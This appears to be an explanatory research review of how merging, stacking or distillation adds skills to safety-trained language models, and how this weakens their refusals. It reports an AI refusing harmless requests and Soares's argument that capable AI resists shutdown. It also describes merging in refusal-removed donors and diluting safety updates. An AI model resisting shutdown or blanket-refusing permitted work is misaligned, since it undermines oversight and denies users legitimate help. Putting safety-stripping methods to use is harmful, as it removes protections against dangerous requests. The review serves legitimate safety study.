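# Adding capability to safety-trained models by merging, stacking or distillation

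## Why researchers add skills to a model that is already safety-trained

Some language models refuse harmful requests because their developers trained them to. Other people can later give such a model new skills by combining its numerical weights with those of a specialist model, attaching extra components to it, or training it on a stronger model's answers. This usually costs far less than building a new model from scratch. But these methods don't normally include more safety training, and the model's refusals weren't designed to withstand them.

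A researcher who wants a chat assistant with a good knowledge of biology might merge a chat model that refuses requests for help with dangerous pathogens and a biology specialist that mostly answers them. A short program averages the two models' weights to produce one new model. The researcher hopes the new model knows more biology than the chat model did, but has to test whether it still refuses those requests, which can depend on the proportions of the mix. In what follows, the chat model in such a pair is the recipient, the specialist is the donor, and the merged model is the composite.

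### How a model comes to refuse, and how to measure it

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that together determine which piece of text it produces next. Pretraining sets them first. The model practises predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and learns language and facts in the process. Fine-tuning then changes the same weights through a much shorter course of training on selected examples. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Because the same weights affect both what the model knows and what it refuses, changing them to improve its knowledge of biology can also change its refusals.

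Researchers mostly measure the damage with a harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when their tests involve no attack. A model that answers 30 of 200 harmful requests has a rate of 15%. The rate doesn't measure how competent the answers are, so a composite can have the same rate as the recipient while giving more competent answers to harmful requests.

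A model can also get a low rate by refusing everything, which makes it useless, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *AlignMerge* (2025), which proposes a merging method meant to preserve alignment, describes a safety-tuned model used in its merges that was prone to blanket refusals on any scenario involving protests or security training. A merged model that kept this behavior would score very well on a list of harmful requests but would irritate many legitimate users.

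People who add a skill to a safety-trained model often can't redo the safety training afterwards. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) points out that the high-quality data behind a model's original safety training are generally inaccessible to outsiders, and that the substitutes are typically worse. A hospital, for example, would like a model that has clinical expertise and keeps its original caution, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists that combination as an open challenge.

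### The sharp left turn

The same question also matters because of a prediction about much more capable systems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, set it out in the 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some AI system will eventually generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He argues that its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers want, will then turn out to have been shallow and will fail to generalise along with its skills. This scenario is called the "sharp left turn", and its slogan is that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

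His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection optimised apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes, and produced animals that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants became able to reason explicitly about genetic fitness but did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

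Soares proposes that an asymmetry underlies the analogy. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a logical structure. He compares this to a well that a system slides into if training pushes it far enough. In his account, the system's goals can vary freely, and no comparably strong pull draws them toward the developers' preferences. He also makes a stronger claim, that growing skill would actively break some of the existing alignment. A system that is good at pursuing goals has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its goals are, and this reason competes with any training that taught it to accept shutdown.

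Soares also said in advance which encouraging results he would discount. He expects systems that have not yet taken the turn to improve on various measures of alignment, creating a false sense of security. He sees a model's ability to learn to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions as little evidence either way. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without taking the turn might too, though he admits he can't specify the thresholds.

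Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy fails. He attributes the rapid rise in human abilities to culture removing a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. Before culture allowed one generation to pass knowledge to the next, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers do not discard learning on anything like that scale, so a new system could not make a comparable sudden gain by retaining what was previously lost. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through such jumps.

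Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, shares Pope's doubts about the evolution analogy but is still mostly pessimistic. He attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously the AI works. The optimists' best point is that people have preferences about things they don't know how to do. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that has learned such a preference can apply it to skills that nobody has yet. This looks plausible while people stay involved and can judge each discovery as it arrives. But if an AI kept generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them indefinitely by itself, it would keep encountering options and concepts that its training never covered, and Byrnes is unsure that its motives would survive. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models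 did not do this to any significant degree, and he told a commenter that observing them could not resolve the argument.

### Composition as a small version of the jump

That last remark implies a limit on what any experiment with present models can prove, but Pope gives a reason to run such experiments anyway. Though optimistic, he thinks it very important to measure how much capability techniques interfere with alignment techniques. Anyone could start on the procedure he suggests, which is to pick one technique of each kind, apply both, and see whether the alignment technique has become less effective. His list of alignment techniques includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. His list of capability techniques includes better rules for dividing computing power between model size and training data, and systems that let a model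 look things up in a store of text.

Pope expects an alignment method to transfer, so that a developer who adopts a new architecture can apply it again, perhaps with some adjustment. Adding a skill to a finished model by composition is a harsher test because nobody applies the method again. Safety depends entirely on the refusals the model already has, even though it now knows more. This is closer to the situation Soares describes, where alignment comes first and the leap in ability comes afterwards.

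The model also gains the skill all at once, or nearly so. A merge is a single calculation, so there is no intermediate stage at which a developer might notice the refusals weakening and step in. Training on a stronger model's answers is more gradual, and a developer can stop to test along the way. Researchers can also give the same biology questions and the same harmful requests to the recipient, donor and composite, then compare the results. If a model suddenly became more capable during an ordinary training run, there would be no donor to test. The experiment is still only a laboratory version of such a sudden gain, since the composite mostly gets skills that some donor already had.

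There are three main ways to add skills to a safety-trained model. Merging arithmetically combines the weights of two models, usually ones that started from the same pretrained model, and needs no further training. Researchers can also attach an adapter (a small set of added parameters), extra layers, or a whole second model to the safety-trained model while leaving its original weights fixed. Distillation trains it to reproduce the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Pope's essay gives a reason to watch distillation closely. He thinks that current models derive their values much more from training data than from architecture, and that the longer-term effects of training models on other models' outputs are harder to predict.

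Suppose the recipient answers 5% of a list of harmful requests and the donor answers 80%. If the composite answers about 5%, the safety behaviour has carried over; at about 80%, the donor's behaviour has overwritten it, and anything well between the two is dilution. These outcomes are regions of a scale, and a composite could in principle fall outside the range by answering more harmful requests than either parent.

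*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives a clear example of dilution, because the donor adds no new skill. The researchers mixed chat versions of two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own pretrained base model, at settings from 0.1 to 0.9. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, safety scores fell as more of the base model went in, and settled near the base model's own level, at roughly 43 to 60%. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, scores hardly moved; Qwen stayed between 60 and 62% throughout. The mixing seems to have changed how the models behaved but left their knowledge about the same.

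The paper concludes from this that merging with the base model, which it calls a "Safety Floor", adds no new risk because anyone can already download that model. This argument is reasonable for a base model, although the further claim that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model would need testing case by case. The argument is weaker for a donor like the biology specialist, because the merged model may combine the specialist's knowledge with the recipient's more general abilities, and perhaps no public model had both before.

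### Practical merges and designed tests

Nearly all the evidence on the three routes comes from practical work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to use and alter. These researchers want a better medical assistant or coding model, and they test whether it still refuses harmful requests because they would rather not lose that behavior. They are not trying to find out whether Soares is right, so they choose donors for usefulness, and nobody is deliberately looking for the largest jump in ability that a recipient's safety training can withstand.

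A smaller group of experiments studies the relation between capability and alignment directly, using methods other than composition. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that when requests are altered without changing their meaning, a model remains useful but its alignment fails more often. *Selective Generalization* plots the capability a model gains in fine-tuning against the alignment it keeps. One of its experiments trains Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tries to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

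OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond, Carroll and colleagues, March 2026) is the closest thing to a designed test of the order Soares has in mind, with alignment first and capability second. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (word-pieces), describing AI systems that choose well in difficult situations, another on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, so any lasting difference in behaviour would have to come from the documents.

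Little of the difference between the three versions lasted. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, they came out in the expected order. In conversations, the good-example and bad-example versions mostly scored alike, and both did as well as or better than the version trained on neither. On tests where the model acts as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. The effect of the documents also faded with distance from their own subject matter, so some of it may never have generalised, and the result doesn't quite support the conclusion that capability training removes alignment. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved during the capability training, which is hardly what one would expect from a simple version of the sharp left turn. Soares, however, has already said that improving scores would not reassure him.

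*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports another experiment, which trained a model for alignment and capability together. Alignment-focused data replaced 5% of the training mix, and the resulting model matched or beat its comparison model on every capability test reported. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, it scored 0.305 against 0.234. So the two kinds of training need not conflict when a developer runs them together. Composition applies when the developer doesn't or can't do that.

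*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes whether alignment survives later capability-focused reinforcement learning as still an open question. Its own experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples. There seems to be no published experiment designed to test Soares's claim for merging, attaching or distilling, though one may well exist in such a large and fast-moving literature.

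## How merging weights adds a skill

Merging needs no new training because it reuses the changes that earlier fine-tuning made. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on biology. Subtracting each weight's old value from its new value gives a list of billions of small changes, and that list is the task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the idea and showed that people can add the list, number by number, to the weights of another model with the same architecture. The general formula is

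merged weights = recipient's weights + (λ₁ × τ₁) + (λ₂ × τ₂) + …

where each τ (tau) is a task vector and each λ (lambda) is its merge coefficient, which sets how strongly that vector counts. At λ = 0 the vector has no effect. At λ = 1, adding a vector to the model that the fine-tuning started from just recreates the fine-tuned model. People usually choose the coefficient by trying several values and testing each result on examples they have held back.

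Ilharco and colleagues tested addition on image classifiers by making vectors for eight tasks, including reading traffic signs and sorting satellite images, and adding them in pairs. On average, a model with two vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the two models fine-tuned separately for those tasks. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%. To test subtraction, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original GPT-2. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's fluency barely changed. A random vector of the same size made no difference, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. A vector can evidently carry a habit as well as a skill, which matters for safety-trained models because refusing requests is also a habit.

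Skills can move between language models in the same way. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, merged WizardLM-13B, which follows general instructions, with WizardMath-13B, a mathematics specialist. WizardLM alone solved 2.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The merged model solved 66.3%, slightly more than the specialist's 64.2%, and followed instructions about as well as before. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 36.6% to 28.7%. (A starting score of 2.2% is suspiciously low for a model of that size, so part of the gain may come from answering in the format that the test expects.)

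Yu and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the pretrained model already had, partly because it usually changes each weight by less than 0.002. Small changes to billions of weights can have a large combined effect, so this is suggestive at best. If they're right, though, a merge like this one adds less underlying ability than the scores suggest.

Merging usually works only between models with a common ancestor. Two networks trained separately from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them weight by weight can mix unrelated parts. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model keep that model's order. They also tend to stay in the same "loss basin", a region of weight space where errors remain low, so a point between two good models is usually a good model too. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* treats this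 shared starting point as the most important condition for a successful merge.

A common ancestor doesn't explain why two skills can share the same weights without ruining each other. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute this to "weight disentanglement", which roughly means that each vector changes the model's outputs on its own task and has little effect on the others. This describes what addition needs in order to work, but is less help in predicting when it will work. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still calls the reasons for merging's success poorly understood.

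### Averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE

The main merging methods differ in how they combine the models' weights. This table applies three of them to a made-up model with four weights. Real weight changes are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. For simplicity, the recipient differs from the pretrained model only by its safety training.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
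| Pretrained model | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Safety-trained recipient | 1.40 | 1.70 | −0.80 | 0.48 |
| Biology donor | 1.20 | 2.50 | −1.04 | 0.80 |
| Safety vector (recipient − pretrained) | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Biology vector (donor − pretrained) | +0.20 | +0.50 | −0.04 | +0.30 |
| Merge by task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.95 | −0.82 | 0.63 |
| Merge by linear averaging, equal shares | 1.30 | 2.10 | −0.92 | 0.64 |
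| Merge by TIES, λ = 1 | 1.30 | 2.50 | −0.80 | 0.80 |

Task arithmetic is the formula above. Here it adds half of the biology vector to the recipient, so weight 2 becomes 1.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.95. Linear averaging mixes the two finished models directly, without using the vectors, in shares that add up to 1. With equal shares, each merged weight is halfway between the recipient's and the donor's.

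SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, is a variant of averaging that tries to avoid a loss of size. Think of each model's weights as an arrow. If two arrows of length 1 stand at right angles, their average is an arrow of length about 0.71. SLERP instead swings from one arrow to the other along an arc. It measures the angle Ω between the models A and B and computes

merged weights = [sin((1 − α)Ω) ÷ sin Ω] × A + [sin(αΩ) ÷ sin Ω] × B

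where α runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). If A and B have the same length, every point on the way has that length too. SLERP handles only two models at a time, and people usually apply it layer by layer. For close relatives the angle is almost zero, and the two shares come out very near 1 − α and α, so the result is nearly the same as a linear average.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out to reduce the interference between task vectors. They noticed that most of the changes in a vector do very little: keeping only the largest 20% worked about as well as keeping them all. In a merge, these idle changes can still water down another model's important ones, and changes with opposite signs can cancel. Their method has three steps:

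1. Trim. Keep the largest changes in each vector and set the rest to zero. In the example, keeping three out of four removes the safety vector's −0.02 and the biology vector's −0.04.
2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. At weight 2 the total is −0.30 + 0.50 = +0.20, so plus wins. Size decides the election, so one large change can outvote several small ones.
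3. Combine. For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the winning sign. This gives +0.30, +0.50, +0.20 and +0.30. Multiply these by λ and add them to the pretrained model.

At weight 2, the merged model has exactly the donor's value, and the safety change of −0.30 is gone. TIES starts from the pretrained model and treats the recipient's own training as just another vector, whose changes it can discard where they conflict with the donor's. If the donor's fine-tuning moved the weights further than the safety training did, the merged model would take the donor's value at most of the weights where the two conflict.

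DARE ("drop and rescale"), introduced by Yu and colleagues, thins out a task vector before the merge. It sets a random share p of the changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about nine changes in ten disappear and the others become ten times larger, so the average contribution of a change stays the same. Each output of a layer adds up contributions from thousands of weights, so the gains and losses largely even out. In their tests, models generally tolerated the loss of 90% of the changes, and WizardMath-70B tolerated 99%, though its 7B and 13B versions did not. If two vectors each lose 90% of their changes at random, only about one weight in a hundred still receives a change from both. Task arithmetic or TIES can then merge the thinned vectors.

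### Why the reference point matters

A task vector is the difference between two models' weights, so it depends on which model one subtracts. The recipient is P + S, where P is the pretrained weights and S is everything the recipient's training added to them, including safety. If the donor also started from the pretrained model, it is P + K, where K is everything its biology training added.

Subtracting the pretrained model from this donor leaves K. Adding λK to the recipient gives P + S + λK, and the safety update S is still there in full. But suppose someone subtracts the recipient from the donor, perhaps because those are the two models they have. The difference is K − S, and the merge becomes

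(P + S) + λ(K − S) = P + (1 − λ)S + λK

The vector now includes the safety update with a minus sign, so adding the skill also removes a share λ of the safety training. At λ = 0.5, half of S is gone, even if the two skills would otherwise be compatible. Linear averaging always has this effect when the donor was trained from the pretrained model, because mixing (1 − λ) of the recipient with λ of the donor gives the same expression. In the table, the average for weight 2 is 2.00 − 0.15 + 0.25 = 2.10, with both changes cut in half. The earlier experiment that mixed Gemma and Qwen chat models with their own base models is the extreme case, because K is zero and the merge only shrinks S.

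A donor that someone made by fine-tuning the recipient itself is P + S + K. Subtracting the recipient leaves K, and the merge is P + S + λK, so S stays whole whatever the coefficient. The refusals can then suffer only from interference, which happens if K changes weights in ways that upset them. (Subtracting the pretrained model from this donor would leave S + K, and the merge would then count the safety update 1 + λ times.)

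This algebra describes weights, and behaviour may not change in proportion. Yu and colleagues found some evidence that shrinking an update weakens the skills it adds. When they dropped 30 or 40% of the changes without rescaling the rest, which shrinks the update by that much on average, the model's skills got noticeably worse. They measured skills, though, and refusals could be more or less sensitive to shrinking.

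Subtracting the wrong base model can also make a method fail. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002 but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues computed WizardCoder's changes relative to Llama 2 and dropped 10% of them, its HumanEval score fell from 63.4% to zero. Anyone merging public models therefore needs to know which model each one was fine-tuned from.

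### An early controlled comparison

*Merge to Learn* (Morrison, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared merging with two better-known ways of adding skills, continued fine-tuning and retraining. The researchers first turned Llama 2 7B into a general chat model with about 275,000 instruction examples. They then tried to add three skills: understanding scientific papers, writing code and refusing harmful requests. For continued fine-tuning, they trained the chat model further on the new examples. For retraining, they went back to the pretrained model and trained it on the old and new examples together. For merging, they trained one specialist per skill from the pretrained model and added the three task vectors to the chat model.

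Each coefficient is the number of examples for the skill divided by the number of general examples, or about 0.22 for science, 0.24 for safety and 0.57 for coding. All scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| | General skills | Science | Coding | Safety | Compliance with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Continued fine-tuning | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
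| Retraining | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Merging | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The safety score averages three tests of toxic text and harmful requests. The last column uses harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a computer process. The model from continued fine-tuning had an almost perfect safety score but refused 84% of these harmless prompts, which means much of its safety came from refusing indiscriminately. The merged model had a lower safety score than the other models but was far more usable. Merging also took little compute for anyone who already had the three specialists, since the merge itself needed no training, but making the specialists took as many training steps as continued fine-tuning.

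Coding improved by less than half as much as under the other methods, and science fell slightly. Morrison and colleagues traced the drop by merging the vectors in smaller groups. The science vector alone raised the science score from 27.8 to 34.8, while merging only the safety and coding vectors lowered it from 27.8 to 18.8. Adding the science vector to that pair recovered about eight points, which still left the score below where it started. A larger coefficient can add more of the skill. In a separate test with the science vector alone and a coefficient chosen on held-out data, the science score reached 38.2, but general skills fell from 49.9 to 47.1.

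For the safety test, the researchers removed about 23,000 refusals from the chat model's training data so that the model would have room to improve. They were therefore testing whether merging can add safety to a model that mostly lacked it, not whether existing refusals survive a merge.

Their smaller merges offer a hint about that. Vectors can be added in any order, so the chat model plus the safety vector can be treated as a recipient. Its safety score is 89.3, which falls to 89.1 with the science vector added, 85.0 with coding, and 84.0 with both. These losses are mild, but the coefficients were low, the donors had learned science and coding rather than anything harmful, and this recipient's refusals themselves came from a merge. The team did not test models that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

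In the same results, adding the safety vector with a coefficient of only about 0.24 raised the safety score from 50.3 to 89.3, so behaviour depends only loosely on the size of an update. A merge that keeps a quarter of a recipient's safety update might therefore keep much more than a quarter of its refusals, at least on tests like these.

Morrison and colleagues also compared reference points, though they looked at general skills rather than refusals. As expected, linear interpolation greatly reduced general ability, because it scales down the chat model's own update, as in the derivation above. WiSE-FT fine-tunes the chat model on the new skill and then adds only part of the resulting change. This leaves the chat model's own update intact, but general ability still fell steeply. Task arithmetic, with specialists trained from the pretrained model, did much better.

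They suspect the narrow training data caused the loss. When they mixed the science examples with an equal amount of general data before fine-tuning, the loss was much smaller. So a donor descended from the recipient isn't automatically the safer choice. In theory, adding its vector leaves the recipient's update intact, but the vector may contain changes that undo part of what the update did.

### Where merging methods stand now

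Researchers have since proposed dozens of refinements. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes a general move away from using one coefficient for the whole model. Newer methods give each layer its own coefficient, choose more carefully which changes to keep, or run sample inputs through the models to find out which weights matter for a task. Other methods keep the specialists separate and train a small router to send each input to the right one, which avoids much of the interference but takes more memory. Akiba and colleagues automated the search for a merging recipe with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the recipe and keeps the best results. They used it to combine a Japanese language model with a mathematics specialist, and the merged model did well on mathematics in Japanese, which neither parent could do.

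It's less clear that more sophisticated methods such as TIES and DARE improve on plain addition. Yadav and colleagues found that TIES beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.3 percentage points on language tasks, using models much smaller than today's. When Morrison and colleagues tried TIES and DARE on their three-skill merge, neither beat plain addition by any useful margin. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports worse results for TIES. Task arithmetic kept improving as the researchers combined more publicly available models, with its relative gain on Llama 8B rising from 0.06 with two models to 0.36 with twelve. TIES stayed close to the base model, with an average gain of around 0.17. They think TIES works poorly when vectors differ greatly in size, as they do when unrelated people train the models in different ways.

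The 2026 survey also reports that no complete theory predicts which abilities will survive a merge. Developers have to make the merged model and test it, and many newer methods use such tests to choose the merging coefficients. If the tests cover only mathematics and coding, these methods will pick the coefficients that give the best scores on them, even if those coefficients make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

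## What merging does to refusals

A model can lose many of its refusals when a merge is chosen by its domain score alone. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, measured this loss in what they believe was the first study of safety in merged models. They worked mainly with two pairs of models. One pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, and MAmmoTH2-7B, which specialises in science and mathematics. The other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model.

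They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each answer safe or unsafe. Their alignment score is the percentage of safe answers, so a score of 91.5 means a harmful-compliance rate of 8.5%. They measured the skill with exam-style questions, in science subjects for the Mistral pair and in biology and medicine for the Llama pair. For each merging method, they tried a range of settings and kept the merged model with the best exam accuracy, as a developer who only wanted the skill would do.

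| | Mistral pair: alignment | Mistral pair: accuracy | Llama pair: alignment | Llama pair: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Donor | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, best accuracy on a grid of settings | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, tuned on domain data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, tuned on domain and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

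With settings from the grid, TIES raised exam accuracy over the recipient by 4.1 points in the Mistral pair and 5.2 in the Llama pair, and both merged models slightly beat their donors. Harmful compliance rose from 8.5% to 27.3% in the Mistral pair and from 2.1% to 10.7% in the Llama pair. DARE-TIES gave almost the same results, while SLERP scored 75.1 on alignment for Mistral and 82.3 for Llama. The exam gains were small, so the amount of added skill doesn't seem to explain the weaker refusals.

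The Llama merge kept more of its refusals even though its donor was much less safe. Its harmful-compliance rate moved about 17% of the way from the recipient's to the donor's, compared with about 70% for the Mistral merge. Part of this difference may come from the coefficients, which the search picked separately for each pair.

### Tuning the coefficients

Hammoud and colleagues then replaced the grid with Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary search. They had the donor generate 1,000 questions and answers in its own field, and searched for coefficients that made the merged model assign a high probability to those answers. This lowered alignment further, to 61.6 in the Mistral pair and 79.8 in the Llama pair, and slightly lowered accuracy.

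Using the donor's own answers as the target probably pushes a merge towards the donor. The choice of questions also mattered. When the researchers took them from real exams, the Llama merge scored 89.7 on alignment, about the same as with the grid. So tuning on domain data doesn't have to reduce alignment this much, but a developer who never tests refusals wouldn't know whether it had.

The safety-aware version adds a second set of examples. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the parent models answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The search then scores each candidate merge on both sets. Alignment rose to 78.1 and 96.0, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the grid's results.

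For the Llama pair, better coefficients recovered most of the lost refusals without retraining. There was little trade-off between the skill and the refusals, since accuracy remained competitive even when the researchers left the biology questions out of the search. The Mistral merge still fell 13 points short of its recipient. Tuning coefficients can only reweight refusals that some parent already has, and Hammoud and colleagues list a well-aligned parent as a requirement.

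These results may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals for the search and graded the final models. The study also did not test for over-refusal, so some of the recovered safety could come from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

Some merges were less safe than any of their parents. The Mistral merge tuned on domain data scored 61.6, below the donor's 64.8. When the researchers merged three models with alignment scores of 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0 and tuned only on domain data, the result scored 49.1 with TIES and 48.3 with DARE-TIES. They also tested an already published merge of seven models, which had been downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. It scored 53.0, although its least aligned parent scored 61.8 and three of its parents scored above 91. Checking only the parents would have made the merge look safer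 than it was.

### Where the donors came from

Neither specialist had been through its recipient's safety training. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B on ten million question-and-answer pairs from the web. OpenBioLLM started from the pretrained Llama-3-8B, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*. Its developers trained it on general preference data, but it never had the safety training that Meta gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

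Both donors were therefore made from the pretrained model, not from their recipients. Hammoud and colleagues define the task vector as the donor minus the recipient. As derived earlier, adding a share λ of that vector also subtracts the same share of the recipient's safety update. The smallest coefficient on their TIES grid was 0.25, which removes a quarter of the update before any trimming.

The two Mistral models may not come from the same pretrained model. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* traces the recipient to version 0.2 of the pretrained model, which handles longer texts than version 0.1 and has a different attention mechanism. Yue and colleagues cite the 2023 paper that introduced Mistral 7B, which suggests that they used version 0.1. If so, the task vector also contains the differences between the two pretrained versions. That might help explain why the Mistral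 pair did worse than the Llama pair, though nobody seems to have tested it.

### A grid of 120 merges

A more controlled experiment gave a less alarming result for harmless donors. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SkillSafe-Bench and made 120 merges for it, one for each combination of three recipients, two donors, four merging methods and five coefficients.

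Both donors were modified versions of the recipient. One had a small adapter trained on mathematics problems, and the other was a public version with the tendency to refuse removed. The researchers gave each merged model 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers both labelled it harmful. This rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84 of the 100 answers they checked by hand.

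These are the harmful-compliance rates for task arithmetic, in percent:

| Recipient (rate before merging) | Donor | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (19.5) | Maths | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| | Refusal removed | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17.0) | Maths | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| | Refusal removed | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
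| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (48.3) | Maths | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| | Refusal removed | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

On Qwen and Llama, the maths donor didn't raise the share of requests answered at any coefficient or with any method, while the donor without refusals raised it steadily as the coefficient grew. Mistral already answered nearly half of the requests, and either donor increased that to between 51 and 65%, averaged over the four methods.

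The maths adapter probably left refusals on Qwen and Llama roughly unchanged. The maths merges scored as safer than their recipients, but most of the apparent improvement came from HarmBench's requests to reproduce copyrighted text. HarmBench's official check counts an answer to these requests only if it closely copies the original. The two classifiers were stricter and flagged 21% of the copyright answers from the recipients and maths merges, none of which counted under the official check.

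For any given recipient, donor and coefficient, the results of the four merging methods differed by no more than 3.5 percentage points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the method. That is fair for these merges, but the methods had little room to differ. When the donor descends from the recipient, averaging the two models in proportions of 1 − λ and λ is the same calculation as task arithmetic. TIES resolves sign conflicts between task vectors, but these merges had only one vector each, so there were no conflicts to resolve.

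The last column of the table helps to explain Mistral's results. At λ = 1, task arithmetic recreates the donor, so that column gives each donor's own harmful-compliance rate. The maths version of Mistral answered 65.2% of the requests, the same share as the version without refusals. Training Mistral on mathematics had evidently damaged its refusals before any merging, whereas the same kind of training left Qwen's and Llama's intact.

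Ma and colleagues suggest that any merge erodes the safety of a weakly aligned recipient. Their numbers fit equally well with the narrower claim that this donor was unsafe and the merge passed on the donor's weakness. Both explanations rest on one model, because Mistral is the only weakly aligned recipient in the grid.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hammoud and colleagues found that ordinary specialists made both of their recipients less safe, while Ma and colleagues found a specialist that did no harm to two of three recipients. One obvious difference is that the donors in SkillSafe-Bench already contained the recipient's safety update, so adding their task vectors didn't subtract any of it. The donors themselves also behaved differently. MAmmoTH2 gave unsafe answers to 35.2% of Hammoud's prompts and OpenBioLLM to 51.7%, whereas the maths versions of Qwen and Llama answered only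 10.7% and 7.5% of HarmBench's requests.

These explanations overlap because a donor made from the recipient usually inherits its refusals, while a donor made from the pretrained model doesn't. Comparing donors with the same parent helps separate the explanations. Ma and colleagues used task arithmetic with λ = 0.6 to merge several other descendants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into it. Qwen's own rate was about 20%.

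| Donor, made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Donor's own harmful-compliance rate | Rate after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Maths adapter | 11% | 10% |
| Refusal removed by editing the weights | 61% | 46% |
| Refusal removed by further training | 63% | 47% |
| Refusal removed by a different edit | 68% | 62% |

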